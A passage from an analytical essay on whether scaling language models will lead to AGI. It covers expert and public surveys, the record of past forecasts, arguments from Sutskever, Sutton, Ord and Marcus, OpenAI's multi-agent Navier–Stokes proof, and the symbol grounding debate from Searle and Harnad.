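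Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the results, gives details that affect how to interpret them. The 1,334 staff came from every department, so many may not be researchers. The 10,980 members of the public came from an opt-in online panel. They could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The published percentages exclude those answers. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. When the pollster repeated the public survey in September, the 39% figure rose to 44%.

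None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so the gap comes almost entirely from how fast they expected it to improve. They also linked AI to jobs in much the same way. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work expected higher unemployment.

### Doubting scaling while expecting AGI soon

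People who doubt scaling can still give early dates for AGI, because the polls about dates cover any route to it. A researcher might give present methods a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and, if they fall short, give a 50% chance that somebody will find the missing ideas in time. Her overall probability would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. She could consistently tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to succeed and tell another pollster that AGI will probably arrive by 2040.

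AI systems could also help to find the missing ideas. An OpenAI researcher with over fifteen years in the field takes roughly this position in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, describing current algorithms as "far inferior to humans in important ways". They need an extraordinary amount of data and learn only superficially after training. Yet the researcher does not expect these weaknesses to prevent rapid progress, in part because increasingly powerful models could speed up the research.

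Many others take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They accepted that AI systems might come to improve their own successors, but disagreed about when. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It asks the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow such development.

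If models do automate research, the distinction between scaling and new ideas becomes less useful. If a scaled-up language model discovered a better learning algorithm that led to AGI, the sceptics would be right that the old algorithm was not enough, but the company that trained the model would still have reached AGI by scaling first.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The polls differ as much in their respondents as in their questions.

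| Poll | Date | Who answered | How they came to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six AI venues | Paid invitation; 15% of those contacted responded |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 303 researchers in several fields, mostly academics | Mailing lists and social media |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April to May 2026 | Experts, superforecasters and the public | Members of a long-running panel |
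| Sacher and colleagues | August 2026 | 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults | Internal company poll; opt-in online panel |

Grace and colleagues did the most to limit self-selection. They knew whom they had invited, paid people to take part and revealed little about the subject in advance. Only 7.6% of their respondents had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts or campaigners are unlikely to have dominated the sample. But that figure also calls for caution, because it means most of the experts were giving a fairly quick opinion on a question outside their daily work. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, by contrast, clearly cared about the subject, but nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the statement and declined to sign.

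Experts' views also vary with their background and employer. In the 2025 interviews, academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that male AI experts were more optimistic about AI than female experts. In all three surveys by Grace and colleagues, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to surpass humans significantly sooner than those with one from North America. More than half of AAAI's respondents were in North America, so a different regional mix might have given a less sceptical result.

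Beliefs also influence where people choose to work. Only 16.2% of the respondents in Højer and colleagues' poll described building intelligent systems as a research goal, and those people were more likely to consider current systems intelligent. Working towards the goal may have made them optimistic, or they may have chosen it because they were already optimistic. The Anthropic poll has the same ambiguity, since a person who expected little from AI would have had less reason to apply for a job there.

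Anthropic's staff survey is also harder to interpret because employees who own shares gain if investors believe that progress will be fast. The company began marketing its shares to investors on 10 November 2026, less than four weeks after it published the survey, according to its *Announcements* page. By the end of that month it was a public company worth $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

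Even so, financial interest probably explains only part of the gap. Staff trying to promote the product would presumably have exaggerated its current abilities too, but they largely agreed with the public about those. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, who include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, asked for the means to slow their own industry down. People who only wanted to raise the industry's value would be unlikely to ask for that, though a skeptic would reply that warnings about a product's power also advertise it. Academics have interests too, since a researcher who has spent twenty years on a rival method has something to lose if scaling turns out to be enough.

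### The experts' record

Todd's comparison found that AI experts had underestimated recent progress, and other forecasts show the same pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

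AI's progress in mathematics also surprised respondents to the larger survey by Grace and colleagues, who had expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize, and AI agents solved one in September 2026. The early solution doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong, but the median expert had given a 40% chance that it would not happen by 2040.

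Forecasts over a few months have also fallen short. In the 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that the best AI model could complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

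In later surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that had appeared in the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. Their forecast for machines that can do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then dropped 13 years to 2047 in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Many researchers seem to have been reacting to events rather than anticipating them.

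This record is a reason to discount confident claims that a particular ability is decades away. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the doubts about scaling. Most of the failed forecasts concern tests with clear answers, on which reinforcement learning works well, and nobody has a comparable record for judging which methods will stall.

### When there is no settled theory

Expert agreement is strong evidence when it rests on a theory that has passed many tests. Astronomers agree about the date of the next eclipse because they use the same equations, which have correctly predicted every recent one. No such theory connects a model's size, or the computing power used to train it, to general intelligence. The scaling law predicts loss, and developers have had some success estimating a larger model's scores on particular tests from the results of smaller models, but no formula links loss or test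 scores to AGI.

Models that calculate a date instead of asking for opinions produce widely different results. Grace and colleagues list several explicit models of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. One uses biology to estimate the computing power needed and has a median of 2052. Another treats progress as a series of rare insights and gives a date after 3000. Newer models use better data but still depend on a judgement about what to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one that originally used the length of coding tasks AI can complete to forecast an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters' latest dates are slightly earlier than their previous ones. Whether such a coder would lead quickly to AGI is a separate question.

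Without a shared theory, the size of a poll adds less than it seems to. Averaging many opinions cancels errors only if they are independent, and AI researchers read the same papers and try the same models. If each person's error has a typical size of σ, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average over n people is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, asking ten people instead of one reduces the error by about 26%, and asking 2,778 reduces it by about 29%. The correlation among AI researchers is unknown, but if it is anywhere near that high, a few hundred extra respondents make almost no difference.

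A majority opinion among experts still shows which possibilities informed people take seriously, so AAAI's result is good evidence against any claim that the field had accepted scaling as sufficient by early 2025. It also suggests that many researchers had met failures in their own work that larger models had not fixed. But the majority adds little support beyond the reasons behind it. If 300 people doubt scaling because they all find the same argument convincing, the argument deserves about as much confidence as if one of them had made it, and an experiment that refutes it should change all 300 minds.

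## The case that scale is enough, and what drove recent gains

The best-known argument for scaling is based on the training objective of predicting text. People write about the world and their own reasoning, so a system that predicted their writing extremely well would need a model of both. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, gave the most familiar version of this argument. By late 2025, he doubted that scaling would be enough, as did Richard Sutton, whose essay on the power of computation is also often cited by supporters of scaling.

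### From prediction to understanding

The argument begins with a mathematical fact about the loss. Suppose the next token is x with true probability p(x), and a model gives it probability q(x). The average loss is then

−Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and changing the model does not affect it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the penalty for having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. Suppose a weather report continues with "rain" 70% of the time and "snow" 30%. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. If it assigns 90% to "rain" and 10% to "snow", the loss is 0.76, and if it assigns 50% to each, the loss is 0.69.

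The next step in the argument is to link those true probabilities to the world, which Sutskever did in a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA the day after GPT-4's release, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He called text "a projection of the world". What people write depends on what happened to them, what they want and how they think, so a network that predicts text well has to represent some of the process that produced it.

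His example was a detective novel. On the last page, the detective has gathered the suspects and is about to say the culprit's name. The task is to predict that word. With six suspects, someone who had followed nothing could give each a probability of one in six, for a loss of 1.79. Someone who had worked out the answer and was 95% sure would have a loss of 0.05, so the objective rewards solving the crime.

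It also rewards shortcuts. A model's training data may include reviews that give away the ending, or the model may have learned that authors seldom pick the obvious suspect. Both lower the loss even if the model ignores the clues. But these shortcuts fail on some new books, and the true distribution covers every book that somebody might write. To reach the theoretical minimum loss, the model would have to use the clues wherever they determine the answer.

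In a 2023 interview, part of which the blog New Savanna transcribes, Sutskever rejected the idea that a system trained to imitate people could never do better than people. One reason to agree with him is that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone who multiplies two large primes can easily print the product followed by its factors, but a system that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, researchers learn their result by doing the experiment, whereas a perfect predictor of their paper would have to estimate the result from the description of the method.

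### Whether training gets there

The prime factors example also shows the weakness in the argument. Nobody expects a larger network, trained on more web pages, to learn a fast way to factor 600-digit numbers. Reaching the minimum loss would require that ability, but training can produce only what a finite network can learn from a finite sample. The same limit applies to every other ability that perfect prediction would require, including the detective's.

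An ability that is rarely needed barely changes the average loss, so training on a whole detective novel might reward learning the author's punctuation more than solving the crime. Supporters of scaling can reply that deduction also helps to predict proofs, court judgments and bug reports, so the total reward for learning it is much larger than one book suggests.

There is some evidence that prediction can uncover hidden causes. Sutskever described an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the review was positive or negative, although nobody had labelled the reviews. However, a reviewer's mood affects words throughout the review, which makes it far easier to pick up than a murderer's identity.

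A standard language model also does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A person could put the novel down and think for an hour before guessing, but a model that has to give the name immediately cannot, however well it has learned to weigh evidence. Writing out its reasoning first gives the model much more computation to work with. But authors usually publish their conclusions without most of the thinking that led to them, so the training text contains few good examples of long reasoning, and developers turned to reinforcement learning to produce it. The argument from prediction is therefore more convincing for broad scaling than for narrow scaling, which relies on the next-token objective alone.

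*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which scaling laws predicted loss accurately but were unreliable for multi-step reasoning. A model could predict text exceptionally well and still be weak at a particular task. This does not refute Sutskever, since none of those models was anywhere near the minimum loss, but it does mean that we cannot use his argument to estimate how much text or computing power a given ability will take.

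### The bitter lesson

Supporters of scaling can also appeal to history. Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, and concluded that general methods that make use of computation had ended up ahead by a large margin. In chess and Go, programs built around human ideas of strategy lost to programs that relied on search and learning.

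His explanation was the falling cost of computation. Over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available, and the systems that can use it overtake the others. Researchers tend to plan as though their computing power will stay the same. If it did, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

The essay is good evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge, but it doesn't support language models in particular, and Sutton is unsure whether they are an example of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

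Sutton's main objection is that language models predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and learns from it, but a language model's parameters stay the same in ordinary use, even when events contradict its predictions. Sutton also thinks intelligence requires a goal, and he does not count next-token prediction as one because predicting a token has no effect on the world.

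Patel objected that a model can notice a mistake partway through a maths problem and start again. He also asked why a language model could not be the starting point for a system that then learns from experience. Sutton replied that in every past case researchers could have started with human knowledge and added the scalable method later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that the reason was psychological, because people become attached to the approach they know.

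The distinction between people's words and the world's behaviour is less sharp than Sutton suggests. Much text consists of program output, instrument readings and match results, where the next token depends on what happened. Reinforcement learning also provides the goal and feedback that he says are missing, at least during training. When Patel pointed to the model that had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is different because its consequences can be computed, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. If he is right, success in mathematics should be weak evidence of progress elsewhere.

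### Sutskever's second thoughts

Sutskever, who had been far more committed to scaling, later came to doubt it. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thought a new age of research had begun. He said companies had liked scaling pretraining because its predictable results made it a low-risk investment. But the supply of data is finite, and he did not believe that 100 times more scale would transform everything.

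His main reason was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He said models resemble the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

Language models certainly take in far more words than people do. In NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), Sutskever puts the number of words a person hears in a lifetime at about a billion. Chinchilla, a small model by current standards, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many.

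He also suspected that test scores overstated progress. Teams that design reinforcement learning tasks may draw on the tests they want a new model to do well on. If training on those tasks improves little else, the scores will rise faster than the model's usefulness. He described a model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

This is consistent with what he said in 2023, because perfect prediction could require understanding even if current training methods approach such prediction very inefficiently. The Decoder (2025) reports his later clarification that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a start-up betting on new research, so he had a commercial interest in this view, as he had in scaling while at OpenAI.

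### The supply of text and the price of learning by trial

The Stanford AI100 study, in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years, reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. Norvig was one of the panel's 12 members. According to Constantin's summary, *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), the panel found that scaling drove the main advances since the previous report, but that good new data is becoming scarce and the computing power for the largest models is too expensive. The panel expects progress to depend more on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. Because longer reasoning also uses computing power, this forecast counts against narrow scaling but partly supports broad scaling.

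Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text because the model generates its own attempts at a task, but each attempt provides little to learn from. In the simplest version, Sutskever explained, the model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, while in pretraining the model's prediction is compared with a correct answer at every token. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power as pretraining.

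Ord estimated the practical effect from charts that OpenAI published for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take 10,000 times more training. He then combined these results with older estimates of how inference compute trades against pretraining:

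| Improvement | Extra inference compute | Extra reinforcement learning compute |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | about 3 times | about 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on a typical reasoning test | about 100 times | about 10,000 times |
| One step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 1,000 times | about 1,000,000 times |

Early increases in reinforcement learning were affordable because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the other leading companies were close. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling reinforcement learning. After that, most gains would have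 to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of each answer.

Ord's evidence comes mainly from one company and a few tests. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI accepted that his framing was useful but called the data on reinforcement learning thin, and added that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimated that the cost of a given test score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer that needs 100 times more computing power than customers will pay for becomes affordable in under two years. In one faster example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent.

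Falling costs only partly answer Ord. They make last year's best performance cheap, but he is concerned with the cost of the next improvement, which starts high again. Part of the fall comes from better algorithms and from smaller models that match older large ones. Ord's critics say this shows that his exchange rates will not stay fixed. A sceptic about scaling could reply that sceptics had said the field would need better algorithms.

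### Ten thousand agents and one proof

By autumn 2026, AI had moved well beyond the systems that Sutton, Sutskever and Ord discussed. The most famous result was OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's system proved that, under a smooth outside force, such a flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The company released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language in which a small program checks every logical step.

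noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* collects the figures that OpenAI disclosed. The model had been in training only since 28 August and was still training, and OpenAI called it significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The effort began on 1 September. Around 10,000 agents worked on the problem at once, in groups whose members could communicate. They had two tools, a saved copy of the internet and the ability to run code. The search took 88 hours and the formal verification another 17, according to Cole (2026), in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is about a century of continuous work. AInauten's *OpenAI reports Navier-Stokes singularity find in 88 hours* puts the total at 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million per agent, and the cost at over $40 million.

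OpenAI has not published a comparison with one ingredient removed, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Pretraining presumably supplied most of the system's knowledge of mathematics, and nothing else would have worked without it, but that doesn't show that pretraining caused the improvement since 2024.

Ord roughly separated the effects of reinforcement learning and inference compute on the gains of 2025 by comparing two Anthropic models. Sonnet 3.6 did not write out long reasoning, and Sonnet 3.7 is a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 scored only slightly higher. Most of the improvement appeared when it reasoned for about 30 times as long. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the answers a little directly, but its larger effect was to make long reasoning worthwhile. The gains from longer reasoning depended on both reinforcement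 learning and inference compute, since the older model could not have made good use of the extra length.

The use of many agents raises the same difficulty. If each of n agents independently has a probability p of finding a proof, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an older model has a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt and a newer one has a one-in-10,000 chance. Ten thousand copies of the older model would succeed about 1% of the time, a single copy of the newer model about 0.01% of the time, and ten thousand copies of the newer model 63% of the time. The success depends on both the better model and the larger number of agents, and dividing the credit into percentages would mean little. The real agents also shared their work, which could have helped them divide up the problem or led whole groups into the same mistake.

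Some researchers think collections of agents have a deeper advantage. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single model trained on many different tasks has to compromise between them. In their analysis, a single model's error shrinks with the number of training examples N as N^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. If a system can send each task to one of K specialists, its error shrinks as K × N^(−1/d), where d is the much smaller dimension of the hardest single task. With D = 20, d = 5, K = 10 and a billion examples, and ignoring constants, the error is about 0.35 for the single model and 0.16 for the specialists. With a million examples, the specialists do worse, at 0.63 against 0.50.

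The derivation assumes that tasks always reach the right specialist and that the single model cannot learn the structure itself. The second assumption is doubtful for a large network, which can learn to handle different inputs in different ways. The derivation also seems to describe the Navier–Stokes run poorly, since the figures that noze collects list one model and no trained specialists. The agents there probably contributed a wider search.

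Other results from the same autumn did not depend on such a swarm. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. That it solved or made progress on around 9% of these open problems with little human guidance suggests that the model itself had become much stronger.

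Human ideas may also deserve some of the credit for the Navier–Stokes result. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster told Live Science, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), that the company took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if OpenAI learned nothing about the method, a credible rumour that the problem had been solved would be a good reason to spend $40 million looking for a solution.

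### Google DeepMind's account of its own progress

AI companies can compare models that outsiders never see. Google DeepMind published such a comparison in October 2026, which Decrypt covered in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but the Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

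This is fairly direct support for broad scaling, from a company that had measured the alternative explanation and found little sign of it. But computing power and organisational investment grew together, and "organisational investment" could include researchers with new ideas. The company's public position has also shifted. In an interview that appeared on 29 November, less than two months after the report, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Either the situation changed quickly or the two statements are about different things, since a lab can release models faster without each one improving more.

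### More computing power, or symbolic methods after all?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of scaling, declared it a failure a month before the AAAI report appeared. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he argued that more data and processors had not produced AGI and that the field would probably need "genuinely new ideas". His example was Grok 3, which had 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still made basic mistakes. Belova and colleagues trace his position to 2018, when he wrote that neural networks had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, causal reasoning or variables like those in algebra. The usual remedy was to add symbolic methods.

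Lean is a purely symbolic method, so Marcus's supporters can claim the mathematics results for their side. A neural network proposed the ideas, and Lean confirmed them by applying explicit rules. His supporters can also argue that reinforcement learning works on mathematics and code because a program can score the attempts, which provides the reward. Marcus made this point in 2025, when he said that companies were showing off reasoning models on mathematics and coding because they can generate large amounts of verified data in those fields. He doubted that the approach would work as well in the open-ended real world.

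Supporters of scaling think the same events confirm the opposite. Proof checkers have been available for decades and did not solve famous problems by themselves, but the models have changed. Even the formal verification depended on the models, because translating a proof into Lean used to be extremely slow. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) compares OpenAI's 17 hours with an older estimate of about 40 hours per textbook page. The comparison is loose, since the 17 hours are elapsed time and many agents may have been working at once, but translation clearly became much faster.

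AI results at the Mathematical Olympiad also favour the models. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which combined language models with formal theorem proving. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, without a proof checker. A more general method had overtaken the hybrid, much as one would expect from the bitter lesson.

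Formal checking returned in 2026 for a different purpose, to pick out correct proofs from many convincing but wrong ones. Nobody can quickly read a long proof of a famous theorem by an unfamiliar author, and 10,000 agents can produce many such proofs. A checker finds the correct one with little effort, although people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Formal checking was useful to both sides of the credit dispute. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that the rival mathematicians had published Lean versions of their own work. But a checker was not essential to discovery. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the next day over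 a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

The symbolic part, Lean, contains rules of logic and no advice about fluids, much as a chess program contains the rules of chess. The warning in Sutton's essay does not apply to Lean, because it concerns systems into which people build their own understanding of a subject. Some current proposals would build in such knowledge. Belova and colleagues, for example, want engineers to write down the concepts and relations of a field, such as medicine, in knowledge graphs and formal logic. They would use these to generate training material for small specialist models, and a coordinating agent would pass each question to the right specialist. This is a real alternative to scaling, but the Navier–Stokes proof does not support it.

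They support it by arguing that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which already have rigorous abstractions. Marcus attributes the same pattern to the automatic scoring available in these fields. The two explanations lead to different predictions for fields that have only one of these features. Medicine has large formal vocabularies of diseases and drugs, but no program can reliably score a treatment plan. An unfamiliar puzzle game has a clear score but no ready-made concepts. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, therefore count against Belova and colleagues' explanation and fit Marcus's better. The results don't show how well the method can do where nobody can write a program to score the output. Freelance work is closer to that case because a person has to judge the result, and Fable 5 had matched professionals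 on only 15.8% of freelance projects.

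## The symbol grounding argument

Sutton, Sutskever and Marcus doubt scaling because of how models learn and how well they generalise. An older objection from philosophy is that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, because the meaning of a word depends on something outside language. If this is right, a hundred times more text would not help, and Rossi's distinction between understanding and predicting would have a clear basis.

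The argument has three well-known versions, from 1980, 1990 and 2020. They differ on whether a machine that doesn't understand the symbols it uses would also perform badly. This difference is crucial for AGI because most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do.

### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program with stored information about restaurants could work out that he did not eat it. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI" and tried to refute it by imagining himself in the computer's place.

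Searle imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, his replies answers, and the rules a program. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. He argues that it has syntax, the rules for handling symbols by their shapes, but no semantics, which is what the symbols mean.

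Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese and that Searle is only one part of it. He answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the story was about. Others suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and he wouldn't know where they came from.

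Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, so he accepted that machines can think. He claimed that running a program is never enough by itself to produce thought. In the Chinese Room, he assumed that the program performs perfectly, so the argument gives no reason to expect a machine without understanding to give wrong answers.

### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepted Searle's conclusion and asked what would give symbols a meaning for the system itself, rather than for the people who read its output. He illustrated the problem with a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very difficult, though codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Learning Chinese from it as a *first* language would,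 he thought, be impossible, because the learner would look up one meaningless string of shapes, find another, and never reach anything that was not a shape. Harnad added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary. Learning from a large body of text alone is close to what language models do in pretraining.

Harnad proposed a solution in stages. He suggested that people tell two horses apart, and judge how alike they look, using iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the senses. A copy is not enough to recognise something as a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, because the shapes of different animals blend into one another. That requires a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything a person might confuse with them. People learn most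 of these features by trying to sort things and finding out whether they were right.

The name "horse" can then attach to the category, and "stripes" to another. Once both names are in place, a learner can acquire new ones through language alone:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Somebody who has seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words, and a word defined using "zebra" would inherit it too. Grounding always starts with the senses, so definitions alone cannot supply it.

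Harnad suggested neural networks as the mechanism for learning the categories, and he listed freedom from the symbol grounding problem among their strengths. Being a neural network does not by itself exempt a language model from the problem, because the networks he had in mind would learn from sensory input, such as images of horses, while a text-only model learns from words. Replacing explicit rules with a network changes how the system processes symbols, but its input still consists only of symbols.

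### How few words need grounding

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many words in four English dictionaries can be learned from definitions and how many cannot. It treats each dictionary as a network, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it helps to define.

The difficulty comes from loops in definitions, as when a dictionary defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large". A reader who knows neither word can't learn them from the dictionary, but a reader who learns one of them in some other way can then look up the other. A grounding set is a set of words from which a reader could learn all the rest, and it has to include at least one word from every loop. Otherwise, each word in some loop would depend on another unknown word. If every loop contains a known word, the unknown words form no loops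 among themselves, so at least one of them is defined entirely in known words. The reader can learn that word, and the same reasoning applies to the rest.

Harnad's merry-go-round can be stated mathematically. A finite dictionary that defines all its words must contain at least one loop, because anyone tracing definitions backwards will eventually return to a word they have already seen. So nobody can learn a whole dictionary from definitions alone, as *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) had already concluded.

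Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues repeatedly removed every word that no remaining definition used, until they could remove no more. The remaining words, which they call the kernel, made up about a tenth of the dictionary. They then searched the kernel for the smallest grounding set.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
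| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |

The publishers of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries intended to define every word using about 2,000 common ones, but they did not keep to that limit. In principle, fewer than a quarter of that number would have been enough. Each dictionary has a vast number of smallest sets of words that can define all the rest, so no particular list is essential. Kernel words also tend to be more common than other words, and people learn them younger.

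The counts are approximate. The researchers ignored grammar and used only the first meaning of each word, which probably understates the size of the sets. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets close to the minimum size but perhaps not at it. Harnad later warned against concluding that a child need only ground about 1,000 words and can learn the rest from definitions. Lexicographers write these dictionaries for adults, and children learn many categories by experience before they can name them.

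Even as a rough guide, the result supports the claim that words alone are not enough, because the smallest set is never empty. But the set is tiny, so on Harnad's own theory a system with modest sensory experience could ground nearly all of its vocabulary indirectly. His argument therefore gives much less reason to doubt a language model connected to a camera and a robot arm than one that has only received text.

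### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied this line of thought to language models such as GPT-2, which researchers and journalists had begun to describe as understanding language.

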